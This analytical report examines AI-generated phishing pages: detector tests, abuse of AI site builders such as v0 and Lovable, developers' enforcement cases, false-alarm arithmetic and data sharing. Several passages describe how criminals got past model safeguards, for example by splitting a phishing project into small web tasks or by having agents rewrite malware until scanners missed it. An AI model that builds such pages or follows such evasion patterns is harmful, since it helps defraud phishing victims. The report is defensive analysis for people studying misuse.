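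Chen and colleagues then retested Saha Roy and colleagues' detector on 1,600 finished phishing messages, each reworded in three ways. The detector scored 0.57 on one version and 0.01 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. It wasn't built to judge finished messages, so the test doesn't refute the 96%, but it suggests that the detector relies heavily on wording, which a criminal can easily change.

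### Recognising a generated page

Blocklists can still catch a generated page after it goes online. Saha Roy and colleagues put 160 generated and 160 human-made phishing pages online as harmless decoys. They reported them all to Google, PhishTank and the APWG, then checked them every hour for up to a week with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from about 80 security tools. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the two groups.

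This result is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that AI-written code hides a page from scanners. But the test used only 20 pages of each kind for each type of attack, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Like other tests with reported decoys, it also provides little evidence of how well blocklists find such pages on their own.

Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the generated pages in Ji and colleagues' test, compared with 53.1% of the kits. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) found that it caught 35.2% of 19,131 real phishing pages. Phishpedia looks for logos, and most generated pages don't have a recognisable one. A detector that read the text could use the brand's name, which appeared in 84.4% of the generated pages.

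GPT 4.1 built the most working pages in Ji and colleagues' test and was also the best at recognising real phishing pages in Ji and Kim's test. It flagged 93.9% of them when given the address, the code and a screenshot. It also wrongly flagged 2.9% of 243 harmless pages and was unsure about another 22.2%. An AI developer could use a model this way to check its own output, but the check would have to work without the address, because a page doesn't have one when the model writes it.

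Ji and colleagues also looked for traces that the generated pages share. On average, 73% of the pages that a model made for a brand looked nearly alike. The generated code averaged between 199 and 811 tokens depending on the model, compared with 28,551 for the kits, or about 13,700 without one very large kit. Many generated login forms had rounded corners and a soft shadow but left the font and line spacing to the browser, whereas the four real login pages specified both. Kits often contained outdated styling commands copied from old pages.

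Using these traces on a blocklist risks false positives. Ji and colleagues compared the generated pages with phishing kits and four real login pages, but not with honest pages written by AI. A bakery that asks a model for a customer login page may well get the same rounded box and default font. The traces would then help to show that AI wrote a page, but not that it is fraudulent.

The researchers recommend combining the AI traces with other signs, such as a brand's name beside a password or payment form. They have not built such a detector, so its coverage and false positive rate are unknown. The traces might not add much, because a bank's name above a password box on a domain the bank doesn't own is suspicious whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

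Traces of AI would also be less useful for linking pages to one another than traces of a phishing kit. A file name found only in Outsider's kit connects a page to Outsider's customers, while styling typical of GPT 4.1 could come from anyone who uses that model.

The traces may not last long either. Kit makers copied the same filtering files from one another for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Ji and colleagues found that the small open-weight models styled their buttons in very similar ways, while GPT 5 styled its buttons noticeably differently. A detector trained on the small models' pages might therefore miss GPT 5's. Some traces do survive a new release, though, since two generations of Qwen had much the same style.

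Chen and colleagues observed a similar problem with phishing messages. They gave the same instructions to six models and ran several detectors on the results. SecureNet, the academic detector with the best overall score, caught only 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model. Another detector with a lower overall score caught 87.8% of them. If the same is true of web pages, a blocklist's operator would have to collect new examples and retrain its detector with each major model release.

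The traces that open-weight models leave in phishing pages could remain useful for detection for longer, because a criminal can keep running an old copy that already does what he needs. Cloaking can still hide a page from scanners, but not from a classifier in the victim's browser.

### From a page to an attack

Ji and colleagues excluded hosting, domain registration and avoiding takedowns from their study. Their pages ran on a test server, so there was no domain to suspend and no hosting company to receive a complaint. The 89.7% success rate is the share of pages that could store a password. Probably far fewer would ever receive one from a victim. Saha Roy and colleagues put their decoys on a commercial host but did not report how quickly the host removed them.

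The page-building tests also leave out the message that brings people to the page. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes an experiment with Harvard researcher Fred Heiding that tested such messages. Reuters sent nine emails written by five chatbots to 108 older volunteers in the United States, and about 11% of them clicked. Emails by Meta AI, Grok and Claude drew clicks, while those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. With only about a dozen people clicking, chance could easily explain the differences between chatbots. The volunteers had also agreed to take part, and people who click a link may not go on to enter a password.

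An AI site builder can handle several of these steps at once. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) describes a test of one such service, Lovable, alongside ChatGPT and Claude. The test covered a scam from the idea to a working campaign, carried out by someone with no programming skills. The two 2026 experiments examined models and coding agents instead, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a site builder would publish a phishing page.

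## What AI developers and site builders have caught so far

Criminals were publishing phishing pages through AI site builders by February 2025. Most public information about this comes from security companies, which can see the pages and the emails that link to them, but not the requests that produced the pages or the requests that AI companies refused. Security companies also sell protection against phishing, so they have a reason to emphasize how common it is.

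### Sign-in pages made with v0

Vercel hosts websites for developers, including pages that customers make with its AI site builder, v0. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, 2025) reported that criminals had used v0 to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including a customer of the login company Okta.

The criminals also stored the copied logos on Vercel's servers, so the pages left no trace in the real companies' logs unless they later sent victims to the real sites. But Vercel had the request, the logos and the finished page on its own systems, so it could have noticed the copying before those companies did.

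Vercel restricted access to the scam pages after Okta identified them, much as an ordinary host would. The two companies also worked on ways to report further pages. Bordjiba and De la Hoz do not say how many pages they found, how long the pages had been online or how soon Vercel acted. Okta's researchers could use Vercel's v0 tool to reproduce what they had seen, so v0 evidently did not refuse such requests at the time.

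The researchers also found public copies of v0 on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with guides to building similar tools. A criminal who runs one of these copies doesn't need a v0 account, which Vercel could close, but still needs an AI model to write the pages and somewhere to host them.

### Phishing on Vercel in 2026

Abuse of Vercel seems to have grown since then. DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, reports that the email security company Cofense saw a significant increase in phishing campaigns on Vercel between 2022 and 2026. Vercel launched v0 only in 2023, so the count must include pages that criminals made without it. DeHarty also attributes particular pages to v0 without explaining how Cofense's analysts told them apart from other pages on Vercel.

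DeHarty's own test of v0 is more informative. Ten months after Okta's report, DeHarty asked v0 for a realistic Microsoft sign-in page, without having an account or paying. v0 still built the page and showed a preview, and it required an account only to continue. The test stopped short of publishing the page, so it doesn't show whether Vercel would have blocked it at that stage.

In some of the campaigns that Cofense attributes to v0, scammers posed as recruiters for Nike and Adidas. Victims picked a time for a job interview and then reached a fake Facebook or Google login page. Another page copied Spotify's sign-in screen, took the password and then asked for a credit card. Some of the criminals connected their pages to Telegram, which notified them whenever a victim typed in a password.

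Two other sources suggest that Vercel and similar hosts have a continuing problem. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) found more phishing on free hosting accounts than in the previous year's study, and they name v0 as one of the attractions. According to Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight*, between December 2025 and May 2026 a mail filter blocked at least 6,283 emails from three campaigns that used free Vercel addresses. The campaigns were fairly small, reaching about 2,030 organisations with roughly three blocked emails each.

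Some campaigns also last a long time on the same host. Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026) describes an operation that was still running on Vercel in January 2026, after another security company first documented it in June 2025. It tricked people into installing remote-access software rather than giving up their passwords, but it depended on the same kind of hosting as phishing. DeHarty points out that an attacker whose page disappears can build another one.

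These reports do not show how quickly Vercel removes a page after a complaint. VPN Central's *Threat actors use Vercel AI tools to create realistic phishing sites* notes that Vercel has an abuse form with a category for phishing and malware. In an undated post on Vercel's public forum, Harm, writing for the company Cloud86, complained of having used the forms several times without an answer. A copy of Cloud86's login page was still online, and customers had already mistaken it for the real one. One post can show that complaints sometimes fail, but not how often, because people whose complaints succeed have little reason to post there.

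A bank that finds many scam pages at once needs a faster way to report them than filling in a form. Replit, which also lets people build and host software with AI, invites security organisations to set up automated phishing reports. Okta's work with Vercel on reporting methods may have led to a similar arrangement.

### The fake UPS page and the arithmetic puzzle

The other well-documented case is Lovable, an AI site builder that also hosts its customers' pages. In August 2025, Proofpoint reported in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that its email filters had flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses every month since February. The pages at those addresses included phishing, malicious software and other fraud.

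At that time, Lovable's free plan allowed five requests a day, and a single long request could produce a whole site. Other users could copy and change any site made with a free account, so one criminal's phishing page could serve as a free kit for others. In June 2025, Proofpoint found a fake UPS page that collected card numbers, personal details and the codes that banks send by text message, and forwarded them to a Telegram channel. It came from a public Lovable project named "ups-flow-harvester". Anyone could have copied the project and asked the AI to change the brand and the Telegram details. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it.

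In other campaigns the Lovable page sent visitors to another site and collected nothing itself. One campaign in February 2025 sent hundreds of thousands of emails to more than 5,000 organisations. The link opened a Lovable page with a simple sum, and solving it took the victim to a fake Microsoft login page that ran on the phishing service Tycoon2FA. A campaign in June imitated the cryptocurrency service Aave in nearly 10,000 emails, and its Lovable page sent visitors to a site that asked them to connect their wallets.

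A page with only a puzzle and a redirect is harder to recognise than a copied bank login because it has no password box. Google blocklisted none of the 2019 decoys that required a human action. Lovable has an advantage because it holds the page's code and can read where the redirect leads. Some criminals also made detection easier by giving their projects obvious names, such as "captcha-office-redirect", which Proofpoint found.

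Proofpoint's researchers also tested Lovable and built working phishing sites with one or two requests. Lovable added deceptive wording of its own to encourage visitors to respond.

Some of the sites Proofpoint reported to Lovable matched a phishing cluster that Lovable's safety team had already discovered, and others were new to the team. Neither company published the ratio of known sites to new ones, which would have roughly measured the team's coverage. Lovable took down one cluster of hundreds of domains in the same week. That is quick for a large cleanup, but the average attack in the 2018–19 victim data was over within a day.

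### What Lovable's own checks stop

Lovable told Proofpoint that it introduced two automated checks in July 2025. One examines requests as users type them, and the other scans published projects daily. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) gave the first results in August. The automated system was blocking about 1,000 projects a day, and staff had taken down more than 300 published sites in the previous two weeks. Both figures come from Lovable alone and cover every kind of policy violation, including phishing, impersonation and malicious software.

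At 1,000 a day, Lovable's automated system would have blocked about 14,000 projects in the two weeks in which staff removed 300 sites. About 98% of the projects Lovable caught were therefore blocked automatically. This figure leaves out bad projects that Lovable didn't detect, so it doesn't show what share of all bad projects the company stopped.

Proofpoint's count of malicious addresses can't fill that gap. Lovable's staff removed 300 sites in two weeks, a rate of about 650 a month. If Proofpoint was flagging 20,000 addresses a month and each belonged to a separate site, the staff were removing about 3% of them. But criminals often create many addresses for one site. The phishing kit Outsider averaged 177 addresses per site, and at that rate 20,000 addresses would belong to only 113 sites, which the staff could easily have removed. Most of Proofpoint's count also dates from before the July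 checks.

Trend Micro, another security company, counted sites and got far smaller numbers. It found 52 sites with fake human-verification puzzles on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify, another host. These campaigns grew sharply from February to April 2025, declined and then rose again in August, a month after Lovable introduced its checks. The August rise is for all three hosts combined, so it could have happened even if Lovable's share had fallen.

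Lovable later added an outside company, Guardio, which now scans every site that customers create there. Guardio's researchers had tested Lovable with a scam campaign in April 2025. Guardio says that Lovable is preventing millions of harmful visits as a result, but it gives no data and is describing its own product. The figure is presumably an estimate, because nobody can count the visits that a site would have had if it hadn't been removed before anyone opened it.

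It is still unclear whether abuse of Lovable fell in 2026. Proofpoint could test this most simply by repeating its monthly count and dividing it by the number of sites on Lovable, since a fast-growing host may attract more phishing even while its checks improve.

Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report* promises action within 24 hours for confirmed violations and gives priority to active phishing. It doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start when someone reports the page or when Lovable confirms the violation. Even if Lovable always meets this deadline, a page it removes in the last hour may already have deceived most of its victims.

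Customers can appeal a mistaken suspension by replying to the notice or writing to the abuse team. In *Project Blocked/Taken Down*, Lovable promises to review every appeal and restore legitimate projects, but it doesn't say how many appeals it receives or how many projects it restores. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts above a certain size to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, the median time they take to act and the error rate of their automated checks. A yearly report of this kind from Lovable would fill several of these gaps, but no such report is easy to find.

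### Which AI services criminals use

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the AI services criminals misuse for phishing with those its customers use in general. The table combines both sets of figures, which come from Unit 42's monitoring data up to spring 2025.

| Type of AI service | Share of all use | Share of misuse for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Website generators | 4.3% | 40.4% |
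| Writing assistants | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| Chatbots | 13.2% | 10.5% |
| Media generators | 24.5% | 8.4% |
| AI platforms and services | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Meeting assistants | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Data and workflow tools | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| Code assistants | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Website generators' share of the misuse is about nine times their share of ordinary use. However, Unit 42 does not say how many phishing pages the percentages cover, so it is unclear how many pages the 40% represents.

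The figures also probably reflect where criminals host pages more than which tools wrote them. Unit 42's examples are all pages on the AI services' own sites. If a criminal asked a chatbot for a page and put it on an ordinary server, the address would not show that a chatbot was involved. This may be why code assistants account for only 0.3%, although they have built such pages in laboratory tests.

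Unit 42 found that criminals had used AI writing assistants to host simple pages with a button such as "view document", which led to a fake login page elsewhere. The pages showed no clear sign that AI had generated them. In April 2026, Trend Micro investigated a phishing attack that similarly misused the storage and sharing features of an AI app called Kuse. An AI company that lets users publish files therefore needs the same abuse desk as any other host, even if its model never writes a phishing page.

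Unit 42 also found that one site builder used by criminals published sites without verifying an email address or phone number. When the researchers tried this builder, they needed only a valid email address and a one-sentence description to prepare a fake Palo Alto Networks site, which they did not publish. The real phishing pages they found on site builders in May 2025 were still crude, and Unit 42 thought most people would not fall for them.

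### OpenAI's scam cases

People mostly use ChatGPT's text outside OpenAI's services, so the company responds mainly by closing accounts and warning others. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted and described more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. These include propaganda and hacking networks as well as scams.

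The table covers five cases from four OpenAI publications: *Cyber Operation* (2025), *Scam operations* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). "Indicators" are clues such as web addresses, email addresses and account names.

| Case | What the users did with ChatGPT | How OpenAI found them | What OpenAI passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
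| China-linked hackers, October 2025 | Wrote phishing emails and worked on malicious software | Not stated | Indicators, to industry partners |
| Scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, October 2025 | Translated messages and wrote posts and website text | Not stated | Information, in an exchange with Meta |
| "Date Bait", February 2026 | Ran a fake dating service | Not stated | No specific exchange reported |
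| "False Witness", February 2026 | Posed as lawyers who recover stolen money | Not stated | No specific exchange reported |
| Cambodian scam network, July 2026 | Invented personas, translated chats and forged documents | A lead from WhatsApp | Indicators, to industry partners and authorities |

None of the five write-ups gives the number of ChatGPT accounts OpenAI closed. "Date Bait" also involved one customer who used OpenAI's API. OpenAI doesn't say whether the indicators included the addresses of live scam sites, or whether any browser blocklist received them.

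These cases also provide little evidence about phishing pages. The closest case is "False Witness", in which OpenAI found a website that imitated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. Its complaint button led to a Telegram account, where the scammers asked for fees. OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote the site. The users mostly asked the model to translate messages or make a reply sound like a lawyer's.

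The FBI publicly warned about that scam in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI may have closed the accounts long before it described them, but it gives no dates for the first misuse or the closures, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly it acted.

The July 2026 case shows that a developer can miss a scam even when it has every request on its servers. OpenAI began its investigation after WhatsApp passed on a lead. A request to translate a friendly message looks innocent, but WhatsApp could receive complaints from the recipients. In at least two of OpenAI's 2025 cases, scam texts reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. In one of those cases, a job scam that OpenAI (2025) traced to Cambodia, the operators used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in six languages.

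Sharing also worked in the other direction for the China-linked hackers. Their accounts overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already publicly described. In at least one case, OpenAI found that the email address behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. An AI company can make this kind of match even when the account's requests look harmless.

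Closing accounts doesn't necessarily stop the people behind them. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to start again and change their behaviour to avoid detection. People whose accounts are closed can also use a competitor's model. The hackers in the first case looked into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI could not confirm that they went on to use it that way.

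### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes enforcement on its chat app, Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Anthropic instructs or trains versions of Claude to recognise particular violations. These versions check conversations as they happen, and Anthropic can act against the accounts involved. The report's overview does not mention phishing. Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures separately, in the EU's standard templates.

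Those figures cover only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, not requests that reach Claude through another company's product. This omission matters for phishing because many site builders use other companies' models. DeHarty mentions DeepSite, a free builder that works with models such as Gemini and GPT and that criminals also use. The model's developer may receive all of a builder's requests through one business account. Closing that account would cut off every honest user, so the developer needs the builder to identify the criminal.

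Google's most relevant case is its lawsuit over Outsider, whose customers got code for scam pages from Gemini. That case links an AI developer's model to phishing pages much more directly than OpenAI's cases do, but Google's figures can't show what share of requests for such code Gemini refused.

### Why the number of closed accounts gives no catch rate

The number of phishing accounts an AI developer says it closed doesn't show what share of them it caught. If a developer closed 2,000 last year, it caught 80% if criminals had 2,500 such accounts, but only 1% if they had 200,000. If the number of closures doubled the following year, detection might have improved, or twice as many criminals might have signed up.

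Published cases are even less useful for this purpose, because the company chooses which ones to describe. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June, describes two propaganda campaigns and no scams. OpenAI may still have found scammers that spring. Its July report describes a scam network it had disrupted earlier in the year.

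OpenAI seems to have an estimate of the missing total. In October 2025, it wrote that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times more often than others used it to carry them out. If "millions" means at least two million, people were using ChatGPT for scams at least 670,000 times a month. OpenAI would also have to publish how many of those uses it refused or interrupted before anyone could calculate a catch rate. The estimate presumably leaves out requests that OpenAI did not recognise as part of a scam, such as a request for a plain web page that a criminal later adds to a kit.

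Wrongful blocks are just as hard to count. A bakery owner whose request for a login page triggers a filter may reword it or try another builder instead of appealing. A criminal may appeal because he loses nothing by trying. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor substitute for a false positive rate. To measure that rate, a company would have to have people check a random sample of the requests and accounts it blocked.

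## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

A blocklist operator works from a page that someone has noticed and may never learn who made it, whereas an AI developer knows the customer but has to guess what they will put online. An AI site builder that hosts its customers' pages has much of the information available to both.

| What the company can see | Developer that only returns code | Site builder that hosts the page | Browser blocklist |
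|---|---|---|---|
| The request, before the page is live | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other requests from the same account | Yes | Yes | No |
| The page's address | Rarely | Yes | Yes, once discovered |
| Whether the page is on the brand's own domain | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints from people who received the link | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Phishing pages made with other tools | No | Only those it hosts | Yes, once discovered |

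### Discovery before the first victim

In the victim data from 2018 and 2019, almost nine hours passed on average between a phishing page's first victim and its first appearance on a blocklist. An AI developer receives the request to create a page before the page has any victims, so a refusal could protect everyone it would have deceived, which a blocklist that relies on reports can't do, however fast it is.

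The head start does not help if the request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user with free Claude accounts in 16 organisations who divided his project into small web-development tasks. The results included a fake antivirus login page that sent captured passwords to Telegram, and pages that showed malicious content only to visitors in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

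Scammers can hide a phishing project from an AI developer by splitting it into separate requests, much as they use cloaking to hide a page from a scanner. The developer has a better chance of detecting the project because it can examine an account's requests together, while a scanner that receives a blank page has nothing to piece together. Anthropic has studied misuse in this way, using a separate summary for each of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

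However, an account doesn't always identify the criminal. In another of Anthropic's cases, extortionists stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks. Tracing the account to its owner would have led an investigator only to the victim. Free accounts, like cheap domains, are also easy to replace.

Developers need outside reports too, such as the lead WhatsApp gave OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse, alongside its own tools and staff. Someone who receives a fake bank message can't tell which model helped write it, so a complaint will reach the right developer only if another company passes it on.

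### A good filter with mostly false alarms

Like Saha Roy and colleagues' detector, any filter on requests has to find a few phishing requests among a huge number of honest ones. In a hypothetical example, customers ask a model for a million web pages a day, and 1,000 of those requests are for phishing pages. The developer can choose between two filters that both catch 90% of the phishing requests, but one wrongly flags 1% of the honest requests and the other 0.01%.

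| Per day | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing requests caught | 900 | 900 |
| Honest requests flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 90% |
| Staff needed to check every alarm, at two minutes each | 45 | 4 |

About 92% of the first filter's alarms are about honest customers, even though the filter sounds accurate. The same filter would work well for a blocklist, which checks addresses that people have already reported as suspicious. If a blocklist received 2,000 reports and half were for phishing pages, the filter would catch 900 of those pages and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Developers who copy a blocklist's classifier therefore can't expect the same results.

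A developer could reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs instead of one. If a second check had the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes were unrelated, 0.01% of honest requests and 81% of phishing requests would set off both. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, a firm preparing a phishing drill might set off several checks at once by opening a new account, naming a bank and asking for a password form.

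How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on how it responds to them. Closing accounts over alarms that are right 8% of the time would be reckless, but a bakery owner whose request is wrongly refused may only have to spend a few minutes rewording it.

### What closing an account leaves behind

Suppose a criminal uses a model to copy the login page of Larkfield, an invented bank, then adds the code to a phishing kit and sells the kit to 50 people before the AI developer closes his account three days later. He can't use that account to make another page, but the buyers can still run the Larkfield copy without the model, and the developer can't delete it. Google similarly couldn't delete Gemini's code once Outsider's customers had pasted it into the kit.

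Closing an account may not stop what the user has already built with AI. Anthropic reports a case on a much larger scale than a scam page, in which a subscriber used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on local computers with a local AI model, so when Anthropic closed the account, it interrupted the design work but did not stop the finished system.

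A developer that finds a scam page in its records can help others find the copies. If the page's code sends stolen passwords to a particular Telegram account, every copy will do the same until a buyer changes the account. A blocklist's operator could search live pages for that account's details, provided they appear in the code a visitor's browser receives, but many phishing kits keep them in a script on the server, which only the host can read.

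A site builder that hosts a scam page can delete it, along with copies other customers have made on the same service. Once someone exports the code, the builder has no more control over the exported copy than any other developer would.

AI may also make it quicker to replace a blocked page. Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. A phisher could probably do the same with web pages, rewriting them until they no longer triggered browser warnings. Blocking pages one at a time would then be even less effective than it is now.

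### From one page to the whole campaign

*PhishLumos* offers a way to act against all of a campaign's pages together. The system uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to work outwards from a single suspicious address:

1. It looks up earlier scans of the address, including where the page sent visitors.
2. If the phishing page is hidden, the system investigates the server, the security certificate and the domain's history instead.
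3. It looks for other addresses with the same features and decides whether they belong to one campaign.
4. It writes several possible search rules for the campaign, usually seven to ten.
5. It tries each rule on a small sample of addresses and keeps the rules whose results fit.

One of these rules looked for suspicious domains that redirected scanners to the imitated organisation's real website. The criminals had set up the redirect to look harmless, but the redirect helped identify 281 new addresses. Another rule combined a domain pattern with the network that hosted the pages, and found 4,118.

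The researchers tested the system on 103 campaigns from records that Japan's national computer emergency team had checked by hand. The rules found every known address for the median campaign, and average coverage was 93%. When the system wrote only one rule and didn't test it, median coverage fell to 2.2%, so most of the benefit came from proposing several rules and discarding the bad ones. Each investigation cost about 25 cents and took a minute. Mail filters and web proxies can apply the finished rules without an AI model.

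The researchers also report that the rules came a median of eight days before the Japanese team confirmed the addresses. This lead must be retrospective, presumably reconstructed from old scan records, because the campaigns date from January 2023 to March 2025 and the version of GPT-4.1 is from April 2025. In live use, the lead would probably be shorter, because the system would have fewer records to search when a campaign was just beginning.

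The false positive rate was one in 1,000 harmless addresses. At that rate, the million daily requests in the example above would produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of phishing requests the filter caught. *PhishLumos* avoids much of this problem by starting from an address that someone already suspects.

After confirming one phishing page, an AI developer could likewise search its own records for accounts that used the same payment card, the same Telegram account to receive stolen data, or nearly identical instructions. These accounts would be much more likely to belong to phishers than accounts chosen at random, so even an imperfect filter would be useful. The search could also find harmless-looking requests that the developer would have missed by reviewing them one by one.

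The link between accounts has to be specific, though. In two of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the users had connected through the same commercial VPN server, which hides its customers' own network addresses and may have many honest users. Closing every account that used it would repeat the mistake of blocking every website on a shared host because one was fraudulent. A shared Telegram account that receives stolen passwords is far stronger evidence.

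### Who shares phishing data

Takedown companies let phishing pages stay up days longer by not sharing their lists with one another, and AI developers could easily do the same. Developers have begun to share some information about misuse, but their main agreement largely leaves out ordinary phishing.

The agreement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members, are taking part. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A prompt that tricks several models into copying bank websites would probably count as a weakness. The accounts belonging to people who used the prompt against Larkfield's customers don't clearly fit any category.

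This narrow scope is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement concentrates on serious risks that existing channels can't easily handle, and that a clear focus keeps members involved. This focus is reasonable for biological weapons, but it leaves phishing to other organisations.

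The most important of these is probably the Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit clearing house for scam data that Google co-founded and Oxford Information Labs owns. Salivio (2026) reports in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early* that the exchange had 95 data sources by July 2026, and that Microsoft had taken in 160 million pieces of data from more than 20 of them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed over 30,000 fraudulent entities from Facebook and Instagram based solely on data from Singapore's government technology agency. Raúl Burgos of Meta said that agreeing a data-sharing deal with a single partner normally takes two years.

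These figures come from the exchange and its members, and they don't include the number of mistaken removals. The exchange also reports that its data contained all 12 fake FIFA domains in an FBI warning before the World Cup began. That is less impressive without knowing how many harmless football sites its searches also picked up, or whether anyone had blocked the 12. In a presentation, Global Signal Exchange (2025) described a planned system for trusted users to report removals and false positives. Results from that system would measure the data's quality better than the amount of data does.

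OpenAI's part in the exchange is unclear. In December 2025 it joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which helped set up the exchange, but the announcement mentions research and advisory work rather than sending data. The alliance has also launched Scam.org with OpenAI and other partners, and says that scam reports the public submits there will eventually go to the exchange.

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and seven other companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026). The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that the signatories will both supply data to the Global Signal Exchange and use data from it. But the accord is voluntary, mentions the exchange only as an example of where companies might share information, and sets no deadlines or minimum amounts. Courington's *Google has signed the Industry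 Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (2026) does not list Anthropic, Vercel or Lovable among the signatories.

Several AI developers exchange scam data, some of which comes from investigations of their own models' users. OpenAI shared indicators about a Cambodian scam network with industry partners and authorities, and Anthropic shared its findings on the Iranian phishing pages with public and private partners. But these were individual cases, and neither company describes regularly sending phishing data from its models' records to the exchange or to a browser blocklist. Google runs both Gemini and Safe Browsing, so it could do this without an outside partner, but it has not said whether it does.

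### What privacy law allows

Privacy law is one likely reason for this gap. A blocklist mainly needs the phishing page's address, which usually contains little personal information, although some criminals put the recipient's email address in the link. An AI developer that only returns code rarely knows the page's address. Most of what it could share is customer information, including names, payment details and conversations.

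European data protection law treats preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but only as far as necessary, and it restricts private records of criminal offences. A developer would therefore need a stronger justification to send competitors a list of suspected phishers than to send Google a web address. If the developer compiled that list with the first filter in the example, 92% of the alarms used to build it would come from honest requests.

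Privacy law allows some sharing of threat information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* confirms that the organisation processes personal data when its members exchange information about threats. But the Forum warns that uncertainty about what companies may share, fear of penalties and fear of helping a competitor can each undermine the exchange.

The accord's signatories want governments to resolve conflicts between privacy, fraud and competition laws, and to protect companies that act in good faith from liability. Clearer rules would help everyone, but protection from liability is harder to accept without a right of appeal. One mistaken report could lead several AI companies to close an honest customer's accounts, and the customer might have no way to claim compensation.

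Oxford Information Labs' *About the Global Signal Exchange* says that members can share data anonymously. Anonymity may encourage companies to contribute, but it also makes a report harder to judge by the sender's record, unless the exchange tracks that record itself. Developers could avoid some of these problems by sharing only a scam page's address, distinctive pieces of its code and the Telegram account that receives the stolen passwords. Each recipient could then search its own records for these details, and nobody would have to hand over a customer's conversations.

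### How much one developer can prevent

Even a very good filter may barely reduce the total amount of phishing. In a second invented example, criminals put 10,000 phishing pages online each month, and one developer's model writes 30% of them, or 3,000. The developer blocks 80% of those, or 2,400. If three quarters of the blocked criminals get the same number of pages elsewhere, 1,800 pages return, and the total falls by 600, or 6%. The developer could truthfully announce that it had blocked 2,400 pages, which is four times the actual reduction.

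The reduction in phishing pages is the model's share of those pages, times the share the developer blocks, times the share of blocked criminals who give up: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6%. A perfect filter would raise the reduction only to 7.5%. With the original filter, the reduction would reach 12% if half of the blocked criminals gave up instead of a quarter. A developer with a fairly good filter may therefore prevent more phishing by helping its competitors block the same people than by improving the filter.

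No one has measured what share of blocked criminals move to another model. The closest evidence, from other kinds of disruption, isn't encouraging. Tycoon2FA recovered within days of a seizure, and the scam centres that OpenAI bans very often try to restart. The example also ignores delays. A criminal who loses a week looking for another tool sends fewer messages that month, even if he eventually makes as many pages as before.

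Open-weight models limit what AI developers could achieve even by working together. Suppose 60% of blocked criminals would switch to an open-weight model or an old phishing kit. Even if every company that keeps its model's weights private blocked every scam request, this would prevent at most 40% of the scam pages those companies' models now write. Training open-weight models to refuse doesn't remove this limit, because users can undo the training and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

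This limit matters especially for login pages because they are easy to write. In Ji and colleagues' test, only GPT 4.1 built working pages more reliably than the open-weight Llama 4, so a criminal who had to switch to an open-weight model would lose little. He might lose more if he relied on an AI agent to register domains, send messages and replace blocked pages, since an open-weight model may be worse at such long tasks. Blocklists don't have this limit, because a copied bank page can trigger the same warning whichever model wrote it.

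### The case for the precedent and the case against it

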